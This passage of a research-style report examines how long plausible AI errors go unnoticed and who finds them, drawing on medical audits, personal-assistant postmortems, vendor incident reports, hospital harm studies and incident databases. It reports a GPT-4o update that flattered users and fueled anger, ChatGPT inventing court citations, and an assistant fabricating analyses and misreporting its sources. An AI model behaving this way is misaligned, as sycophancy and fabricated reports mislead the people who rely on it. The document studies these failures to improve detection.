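The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, with the rate of significant issues in the BBC's share of the answers falling from 51% to 37%. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later edition seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still cites the 2025 figures. It also cites a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, so many people are exposed to such errors.

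Pimenta counted inventions per sentence (1.47%) and Kornblith per document (42%), so their figures are closer than they look. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about 36% of 30-sentence documents would contain at least one. Errors may cluster in difficult cases, which would lower that share. A hospital comparing two products should check whether the suppliers quote errors per sentence or per document.

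### Whether readers notice wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarize, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions. When the clinicians had help from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them images meant to explain the AI's output did not significantly reduce this drop.

The experiment showed that wrong advice can mislead trained readers, but the size of the effect may not be the same with today's assistants. A clinician who repeatedly sees biased advice may become suspicious. But the assistant in the hospital example gets one stopping date in 200 wrong, so a doctor who has just read many correct dates has good reason to trust the next one. *First, do NOHARM* warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

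More recent evidence suggests that whether reviewers catch an error depends on its form. In the children's emergency department that Yesil describes, clinicians missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations, and AI Consult made the same kind of mistake in Kenya. Reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the 1,469 consultations, and 14 of those involved a misread drug name or abbreviation. The tool once expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Most readers would notice that error, but they could easily miss a wrong expansion that fit the patient's symptoms.

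Clinicians may also seek advice mostly in the cases where they are least able to judge it. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Penda's staff used the original tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases, and relied on their own knowledge and experience to decide whether to follow its advice.

Readers also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomized study in which 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They used no AI for two cases, could consult GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate suggestions from the model, and they would have scored higher if they had included everything it suggested. Similarly, the Kenyan trial's expert panel rated 918 of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice as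 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

A simple warning to distrust AI is a poor remedy, because it may lead readers to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Pressure to follow AI advice has a similar drawback. Penda coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but the same coaching could make a clinician more willing to accept a wrong alert. A hospital could test for both problems by mixing a few known errors into correct drafts, then counting how many errors its doctors accept and how many correct statements they remove. It would have to use practice cases so that no planted error could reach a patient.

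### Why omissions are harder to notice

To notice an omission, a reader has to know, or work out, what should be there. A reader who doubts a stopping date can look up one line in the patient's chart, but checking that a summary has left out no important drug can mean reading the whole chart. *First, do NOHARM* points out that an incomplete answer also looks the same as a complete one.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in that study. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions and also found more harm from omissions than from wrong recommendations in every model. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for harm from wrong recommendations. The grader was Anthropic's Opus model, which also graded its own answers and gave them the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less convincing than the overall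 pattern.

The tool at Penda could show a green check mark even when it had missed a problem. Korom and colleagues compared its final signal with the physicians' ratings, including for visits where it ran in the background and showed clinicians nothing. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the treatment signal was green. Three of the seven safety reports from the group with the tool involved problems it had failed to flag: a misdiagnosed ulcer in a child, an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy and a missed positive test result.

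Omissions are also harder to count fairly, because every summary leaves something out and the rate depends on what the grader thinks it should contain. The automatic grading in *First, do NOHARM* often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a written consultation to cover. General-purpose models did better when their instructions encouraged complete recommendations, so some omissions may reflect how much detail the user asked for.

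An audit can make explicit what a summary should contain by starting from the source document. Before reading the AI's summary, a reviewer lists the facts in the chart that the next doctor will need, then checks whether the summary includes each one. This takes longer than checking the statements in the summary, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will find invented facts and miss most omissions.

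AI can also help people make fewer omissions of their own. In the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the AI tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and examining patients, which was the largest improvement in the study. Missing details were among the problems that became less common.

### What an error rate says about harm

One objection to all these audits is that a count of wrong outputs is weak evidence of how many people were hurt. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that the evidence establishes credible hazards but not how often AI injures patients under supervised use. They cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. They also argue that correct output isn't necessarily safe, because accurate advice can cause harm if it sends a specialist more patients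 than the specialist can see.

The objection holds for injuries, because nobody knows what fraction of the harmful advice in Kenya injured someone. The fraction could also vary widely between settings. A wrong dose is less dangerous in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription than in a chatbot's answer to a patient at home.

However, error rates are much easier to measure than injuries. The audit of 1,469 consultations estimated the rate of harmful advice at between 6.5% and 9.3%, while a trial with more than six times as many patients could not determine whether the tool slightly reduced treatment failures or had no effect. After a developer releases a new model, an audit of a few hundred outputs could reveal a large rise in errors within days. Detecting a change in injuries could take years, and by then the developer might have replaced the model again.

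Outcome measures can also mislead. Korom and colleagues measured how often patients sought care elsewhere after a visit to Penda, a possible sign that treatment had failed. They did so after 7.9% of visits in which a physician judged some of the medication inappropriate, and after 12.3% of visits in which all of it was judged appropriate. The researchers suggest that patients' decisions depended on whether they felt they had received the medicine they needed. A clinic that relied on this measure alone would wrongly conclude that inappropriate prescribing helped its patients. Unnecessary antibiotics also harm other people by helping resistant bacteria spread, and a follow-up call to the patient would not detect that harm.

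## How long silent failures last and who finds them

An audit measures how often a system goes wrong, but it can't show how long an error would have lasted if nobody had looked. Postmortems, which engineers write after a failure to record its cause, timeline and repair, give some evidence of that. Organizations rarely publish them for wrong output, and the most detailed set comes from one man's personal AI assistant.

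### Twenty-two failures in one assistant

Wu's assistant has run on a single computer since March 2026. It sends him messages over WhatsApp and Discord, keeps more than 1,000 notes, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, several of which use language models to write digests. Wu wrote postmortems for 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June. In each one, something was wrong while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. Those indicators included 4,286 tests of small pieces of code and 827 checks on the system's rules and settings.

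People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output as a user would and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived. The tests found almost none, partly by definition, since a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu estimates that discovering these failures took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them.

The shortest silence lasted 13 hours and the longest 60 days, and neither came from a plausible error. In the 13-hour case, the assistant wrote a note into a file that the software reserved for control commands, and its owner then got no replies. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system denied access. The same restriction blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which his diagnostic software recorded as normal.

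Only four of the 22 incidents involved false content that looked genuine. Wu's summary table lists them as going unnoticed for hours to days, but his description of one suggests a longer period. A weekly review that contained leftover headings instead of findings passed casual inspection for weeks.

### How an error page became a platform crisis

One of the four began with a single malformed character:

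1. A nightly job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches, to collect findings from each batch.
2. Text copied from a website contained the malformed character. The program stopped partway through writing a request, so the server received an incomplete one and replied with an error message.
3. The job printed its error messages to the same channel that carried its findings. The next program therefore stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as a finding.
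4. The job then asked a language model to find themes across the stored findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

No alarm went off. Wu added several defenses afterwards, but the most effective was a change of a few characters that sent error messages to a separate channel.

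He calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fits the context but is false. The term is narrower than plausible error, because a model can write a wrong date even when everything around it works. If the hospital's records system failed to load a prescription and the assistant filled in a typical six-month course, that would be fail-plausible, and engineers could prevent it by making the assistant stop when a record is missing. That fix would not help if the assistant received the right date and copied it wrongly.

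In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant told him to change a security setting on his computer. In a third, it announced the public release of a software version that existed only in Wu's list of changes.

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger sets off the failure, and here it was the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the failure, here the shared channel for errors and findings. The concealer hides the failure until a person notices it, and here it was presumably the lack of any check on the digest's content.

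He argues that fixing only the trigger is superficial, because odd characters will always turn up on websites, whereas the system's owner controls the amplifiers and concealers. He once restored a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic tool made the same mistake in eight others. Dividing causes this way helps when nobody knows the trigger. The hospital may never learn why its assistant gets one date in 200 wrong, but it can remove a concealer by regularly comparing some summaries with the charts.

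Wu's checks were much better at preventing repeats than at finding new problems. He reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that his checks at the time would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking the relevant aspect of the system.

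All these figures come from one system, whose unusually attentive owner set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output as a user would. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, an AI model that had helped him build the system, and no independent rater checked their classifications. Claude also helped write the postmortems and drafted the paper.

The collection also lacks the longest silent failures. It could not include any failure that was still silent in June, and the assistant was only about three months old, so no failure in the collection could have lasted half a year. There is little other evidence on duration. *Evaluation Blindness* gives a median time to discovery of 72 hours for its 36 public incidents and 720 hours for the five in which the evaluation itself was faulty, based on labels assigned by one person.

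### An automatic reader

If people find most silent failures by reading the output, software might do some of the reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt in which five fixed rules search the assistant's messages for signs of earlier incidents, such as error codes in a digest or repeated filler. When a rule finds something, a language model reads the message and must quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that does not appear in the message.

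Wu tested the fixed rules on stored examples. The rules flagged all six known failures and none of the four sound messages, but missed all four failures of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance. He also labeled 24 past incidents by whether any reader of the output could have detected them. Three were clearly detectable and five were partly detectable. The other 16, such as a job that never ran, left no false text to find.

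Before fully deploying the observer, Wu wrote down how he would judge it. It flagged nothing during the 12 days he analyzed, so he reports its precision (the share of flags that are correct) as undefined rather than advertising a lack of false alarms. It had still flagged nothing by early October.

On 18 August Wu noticed that the nightly summary contained a credibility label the assistant had invented, and that it rated a social media source as more reliable than his rules allowed. None of the five rules could detect either problem, so he added a sixth the same day. Later that month he noticed that nearly all the summary's citations came from a single calendar month. His first repair passed 22 new tests but only moved the bias from one end of the archive to the other. The summary's footer also counted 19 sources as analyzed in depth, although four of them had never reached the model.

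In September Wu found a much longer failure. For about five months, two jobs had been sending content to the note-saving program in a format it could not read. The program discarded the content, saved a meaningless note and reported success. It had saved 327 such notes, which fed into the weekly review and the nightly summary. Wu discovered them by accident, when a count he needed for another purpose came out as zero.

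The observer had ten silent failures of its own during the study, and Wu found an eleventh afterwards. The observer read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document broke off mid-word. Its automated tests added invented failures to its real records for about two months. On its first day of full operation, it reported that its findings affected the system's quality scores, but a programming mistake kept them from doing so. Wu found most of these problems through audits and by reading the observer's reports skeptically.

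An organization could use such a checker to watch for errors it has already seen, which would leave people more time to look for new ones. It would also have to test the checker, for instance by planting a known error and confirming that the checker raises an alert. Measures of quality that don't depend on known patterns may be better at detecting new failures. Pandey and Singh found that their software was losing parts of conversations only because a test of conversational consistency gave unexpectedly low scores.

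### Degraded answers at large services

A large AI service has millions of readers who might notice a fault, but the company has to distinguish their reports from the complaints it receives every day.

In early August 2025, some Claude users reported that its answers had become worse. The symptoms included odd characters and broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, eventually traced them to three bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

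Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. The earlier bug lasted 30 days, and the investigation began about three weeks in. Anthropic says detailed user reports helped it find and isolate the bugs.

The share affected depends on whether one counts requests or people. The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* reports that about 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong server. These figures are compatible because one person can send many requests. Even at 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have about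 a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if each were independent.

In practice they were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got many poor answers in a row while others got none, which helps explain why the complaints seemed inconsistent.

OpenAI found a different problem within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

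OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. User ratings were a poor safeguard because people can enjoy an agreeable answer that is bad for them. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem.

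OpenAI has not published how many people received harmful answers, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, which is a rough measure of exposure.

Anthropic published a comparable account in April 2026, after users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. The first made the model reason less by default so that it would respond faster. The second was a bug. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once after a session had been idle for over an hour, but it kept deleting it at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of its code.

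The reasoning bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Once engineers were looking for it, they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction about length had also passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, a broader set of evaluations was run, and one showed a 3% drop.

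| Fault | Began | Company reversed or fixed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Second bug in Claude's answers | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 10 days |
| Overly agreeable GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | From 28 April 2025 | 4 days |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
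| Claude Code loses earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code told to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

These durations run until the repair, so they are not directly comparable with Wu's silences, which end when somebody notices. Users noticed several of the faults quickly, and much of the remaining time went into confirming that something was wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. A company that records only the date it confirmed a problem would leave out the time between users noticing the problem and that confirmation.

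Companies also choose which failures to write about, and these were conspicuous enough to cause public criticism. Programmers quickly find out when code does not run, and a personality change is obvious to anyone who talks to a chatbot daily. If an update had made ChatGPT slightly worse at giving drug doses, users would have found it much harder to notice. Anthropic thanks users for the reports that allowed it to fix Claude Code but does not say how many people or answers were affected.

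### Who reports failures in cloud services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader sample. It compares Microsoft's internal records of incidents in its generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024 with those of its other cloud services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automatic monitors detected the rest.

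Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% elsewhere, so simply making them more sensitive would have taken up more of engineers' time. The AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve on average, and those that people reported took longer than those that monitors detected.

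Most of the incidents behind the 38.3% figure were delays, outages and failed installations, so it does not describe plausible errors specifically. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 14.5% involved what they call invalid inference, in which the service returned an answer with no error message but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often identified these incidents. The share that people report is probably higher for wrong answers than for outages, but Chen and colleagues do not give separate figures.

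Microsoft's records begin when a person or an automated system opens a ticket, so they leave out failures that went undetected. In those records, low-severity AI incidents took much longer to resolve than more severe ones, often because engineers left them open. An error that does a little harm to many people could easily get a low severity grade and stay unfixed for a long time.

### What an incident record needs

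Wu proposes that reports on silent failures include how long the failure lasted before anyone noticed and who noticed it. These would supplement the details recommended in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which help establish the cause. That paper recommends that a report identify the exact model and system version and the tools the AI used, and include the relevant activity logs with private details removed. It also recommends that developers keep a log of changes, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the problem.

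The postmortems suggest recording when someone first noticed the problem separately from when the organization confirmed it. The record can also include AHRQ's question about how staff discovered an error. The table shows how the hospital might record its wrong stopping dates. The date of the pharmacist's first correction is assumed.

| Field | Entry for the hospital's wrong dates |
|---|---|
| When the error began | First week of use, from the earliest wrong summary |
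| When somebody first noticed | Second week |
| When the hospital confirmed it | End of the seventh month |
| Who noticed, and how | A pharmacist, while checking prescriptions; later an auditor, by comparing summaries with charts |
| Outputs affected | 60 wrong dates in 12,000 summaries, from a full audit |
| Version | The model and software in use, with the date of each change |

It is realistic to assume that the pharmacist first caught an error in the second week, because the assistant produced about two wrong dates a week and the pharmacist caught three-quarters of them. With only one field for discovery, the hospital would enter seven months and might conclude that nobody could see the error. Recording both times points to a different problem, which is that the pharmacist's corrections never reached anyone who could act on them.

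Some entries will be estimates. If nobody knows when an error began, investigators can record the last output they know to be correct and the first they know to be wrong. They should report the number of affected outputs alongside the total number of outputs, and say how they counted. If the error rate changed, as it did when Anthropic's routing bug grew from 0.8% to 16%, they should give a figure for each period.

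An organization can fill in these fields only if the evidence still exists. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation begins, and store logs longer for riskier uses. An extension cannot help if nobody notices the error before the logs expire. The hospital's summaries stay in its patients' records, so an auditor can still count the wrong dates after seven months. But if the supplier kept its logs for only 30 days, nobody could check what information the assistant had received when it wrote most of the summaries.

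## What reporting systems receive and what they miss

The pharmacist in the hospital example corrected 45 wrong dates and reported none of them, so the hospital's incident reports contained no sign that the assistant had a problem. To measure what a reporting system misses, researchers need a second count of the same events that doesn't depend on reports. The US government has made such a count for hospital care in general. For AI errors, there are mostly partial records, and each overrepresents a particular kind of event.

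### Tracing harm to hospitals' own systems

Reviewers for the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found 299 harm events in the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. The patients were a representative sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), OIG counted any undesirable clinical outcome that resulted from medical care or occurred in a health care setting, unless the underlying disease had caused it. The definition included failures to provide needed care and applied whether or not the harm was preventable.

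HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each event, and published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals answered for 266 of the 299 events. Their systems had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%. OIG could not tell for the other 16%, so the systems may have missed as many as 65%. An event counted as missed if it was absent from these systems, even if staff had known about it at the time.

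An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), put the missed share at 86%. Hospitals have probably improved, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, whereas the 2025 study also counted events that hospitals found in other ways. Hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

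### Why hospitals missed the events

The hospitals' explanations appear in TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

| Hospital's explanation | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm, for example because it was a known complication or side effect | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's underlying disease | 20% |
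| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
| The harm occurred after the patient left hospital | 4% |

(Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for the third explanation.) Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that several hospitals required staff to record an event only if it led to serious injury or death. Only 8% of the missed events were lapses by the hospital's own standards, so reminding staff to follow the existing rules would have recovered few of the others.

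The two most common explanations would also apply to harm from many plausible errors, such as the bleed in the hospital example. OIG was looking at harm during hospital stays, so the 4% for harm after discharge probably understates that problem. The problem matters for errors found late, such as a drug continued for three months too long, which harms the patient at home.

Hospitals were no more likely to capture the more severe events than those that caused temporary harm. An organization therefore cannot assume that it hears about its worst cases and misses only trivial ones. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals missed 46%, which OIG thought might reflect the more complex care that teaching hospitals provide.

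### What hospitals did with the events they captured

OIG had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48, and 11 of the investigations led to a change, such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals' reasons for not investigating were much like their reasons for not recording events. They thought that nobody could have prevented the harm, that staff had already found and fixed the cause, or that the event was an expected risk of the treatment. Hospitals disclosed roughly a third of the harm events to patients.

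Few events reached an outside body. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion memo to the main study, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, and hospitals reported five. States required reports of eight events and received one, about a patient whose treatment for blood clots caused excessive bleeding and permanent brain injury. Two of the seven missing reports concerned events that contributed to deaths. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery, and hospital staff could not confirm whether anyone had reported the event. These numbers are small, but they show that hospitals do not always report events they have on file, even when the law requires it.

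Hospitals sometimes misread the criteria. One did not report a gut infection because staff believed the patient arrived with it, though HHS OIG's physicians determined that it developed more than three days later. OIG recommended that two federal agencies lead work on shared definitions and a common classification of patient harm. Both agreed, but OIG's tracker lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

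The patients in this study were in hospital in 2018, before anyone used today's language models to write medical notes. OIG's reviewers relied on medical records to decide what had happened, which would be harder in a similar study now that AI tools write parts of those records. If a summary gives a wrong stopping date and later notes copy it, a reviewer may conclude that the patient took the drug as planned. To catch the error, the reviewer would need to check documents the AI did not write, such as the original prescription.

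### Few hospital reports name AI

Pennsylvania's patient safety database is the largest of its kind in the US, according to *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, a Betsy Lehman Center interview with the research director of the agency that runs the database. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) searched this database for events involving AI and found "very few" in which a report described AI as a cause or contributing factor. Taylor gives no count and searched a limited sample, so the finding can't be used to calculate a rate.

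Most of the AI reports in the sample described software that prevented or detected a problem. In several, AI found something significant on a scan that a human reader had missed. In others, it warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed, though staff often arrived too late to prevent a fall. The few reports of problems attributed to AI involved misread images and a monitoring program that started sending far more notifications. The increase reportedly delayed staff in noticing an urgent finding.

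Incident reports can't establish that AI prevents more harm than it causes, because people are more likely to notice a human error that AI catches than one it shares or introduces. When software finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, somebody compares the two readings and discovers the human error. When both miss the fracture, or the radiologist accepts a wrong reading from the software, nobody has a reason to file a report.

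The Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that published the study, sees three ways in which its data could understate AI's role:

- The person reporting may not write "AI" or the name of the product, so a search does not find the report.
- Staff may not know that a tool uses AI, or that its design contributed to the event.
- A clinician may follow a poor recommendation, and nobody may recognize the error until much later.

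The agency asks hospitals to include the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and the product's name in their reports. This would help with the first problem but not with the other two. Rebecca Jones, the research director, adds that it is sometimes unclear what counts as an event, such as when a clinician rejects an unsuitable AI recommendation. Clinicians may not report these rejections because they see them as a normal part of working with AI.

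Medicare has proposed a similar remedy. One activity in its 2026 quality program, described in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, is to add a field for "AI-attributable events" to a practice's safety reporting system. The field would cover both harm and near misses involving any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. Analysts would not have to search for keywords, but staff could fill in the field only if they recognized that a tool had contributed to the event.

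Sometimes the reporting form makes incidents hard to report. In England, AI scribes are already common in general practice, but the medicines and devices regulator received only five reports about them in the 12 months to May 2026, according to figures obtained by HSJ (2026). The reports covered incorrect information, patients' consent and errors in saving files. HSJ searched the regulator's reporting website for the 23 suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. The regulator then added the other 20. Users could have filled out a separate form, but someone who had just corrected a note during a busy clinic was unlikely to look for it.

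Five reports are weak evidence of these tools' error rate. Researchers who look for errors get a different impression. Raj Ratwani, who directs a US center for human factors in health care, called the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

### Reports about AI medical devices

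Regulators can tell which medical device reports concern products that use AI, because the reports name the product. But the reports often do not show whether the AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 safety reports about AI-enabled devices from the FDA's database. They judged 25.2% potentially related to the AI, and another 34.5% contained too little information to judge, so the true share could be as high as 59.7%.

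A report about an imaging device may concern the software that marks suspicious areas, a cable, a network fault or the person using it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reported events. The database labeled 231 of them as malfunctions, but many reports attributed the problem to the user. One user got a false result after inserting an expired cartridge of test strips. Comparing devices by the number of malfunction reports would make this one look dangerous, largely because of user errors.

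The database also has no measure of severity beyond the type of event, such as malfunction, injury or death. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 of its reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events in the database: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

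Those 489 events came from 36 devices, or 5.2% of the devices in the study. The other 655 or so had no reported events. Some may be very safe or have few users. But software that misses a small tumor leaves the doctor with a scan that looks normal, so a device whose errors are mostly plausible could also have no reports. The lack of reports would be easier to interpret if manufacturers published more of their own test results, but 71.8% of the devices had no published safety assessment results.

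### What becomes news

The public AI incident databases depend mostly on journalists, who need a story with an event, a victim and preferably a date. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 media and other public reports behind them. Typical incidents ranged from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. One incident might have a single report and another 58, so some are much better documented than others.

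The founders of the database took inspiration from aviation, where public accident records have helped the whole industry learn. But aviation records come from specialist investigators, which AI databases lack. Richards and colleagues describe an effort to fill this gap by asking companies for official responses, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had a response from a developer, a deployer or another party involved.

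Harm that develops slowly is especially hard to report as news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children from three public repositories. It warns that this method favors "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events", and that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. Every account came from an intermediary, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than from a child.

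*Whose Risks Count?* notes that the databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. An assistant that a small Portuguese company sells to local accountants could make many errors without anyone outside Portugal hearing about them.

These biases change over time, which makes incident counts from different periods harder to compare. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects. When AI gets more public attention, people report more incidents, even if the systems are no worse. As AI becomes routine, individual failures attract less coverage. A steady count could therefore hide a rising number of errors.

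### What reaches the courts

Court records are more detailed than news stories, and a judge has usually heard from both sides. But court records overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the plaintiff's lawyers $5,000. Anyone with a legal database can do this check within minutes, and if the search finds nothing, there is little to dispute.

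A false description of a real ruling is much harder to catch. Suppose an AI assistant cites a genuine ruling and claims that it lets tenants withhold rent for any defect, when it actually covered only defects that made a home unsafe. Because the name, date and court are correct, the opposing lawyer has to read the ruling to find the error, and the lawyer who cited it can reply that the ruling is open to interpretation. Lawyers overstated precedents long before AI, so a judge who rejects the argument may have no reason to ask whether software wrote it, and the judge's decision would then not mention AI.

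Uneven detection can greatly distort the record. In a hypothetical set of 500 AI errors in legal briefs, 100 are citations to nonexistent cases and 400 are misdescriptions of real ones. If courts identify 80% of the fabricated citations as AI errors but only 5% of the misdescriptions, the record will show 80 fabrications and 20 misdescriptions. Fabrications will seem four times as common as misdescriptions, when they were actually a quarter as common. If law firms then began checking automatically that every cited case exists, the number of recorded AI errors could fall sharply while the misdescriptions continued.

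### What reaches investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about matters that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in these companies' securities filings. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed US companies. Then they searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the 12 months after each incident.

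| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 |
| A legal consequence of the incident, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| General language about a similar technology or type of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |
| Total | 307 |

The companies substantively disclosed seven incidents, or 2.3%. Of the 278 incidents with general language, only 84 had language that matched both the technology and the harm. An investor could learn from such filings that a company considers AI risky, but not that its AI had already hurt someone.

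Most of the disclosed incidents had affected a company's accounts or led to formal legal or regulatory action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise. Severity seemed to matter less, although seven disclosures are too few to establish a pattern. Of the 42 severe incidents, 40 had no substantive disclosure.

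Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure does not mean a company broke the law, since US law did not specifically require companies to report AI incidents and many of the incidents may not have mattered to investors. Their 307 incidents include only those that attracted enough publicity to enter the database and whose records named a company they could match to a listed US one. They excluded 243 incidents because the companies were private. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, which also compares incidents with filings, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

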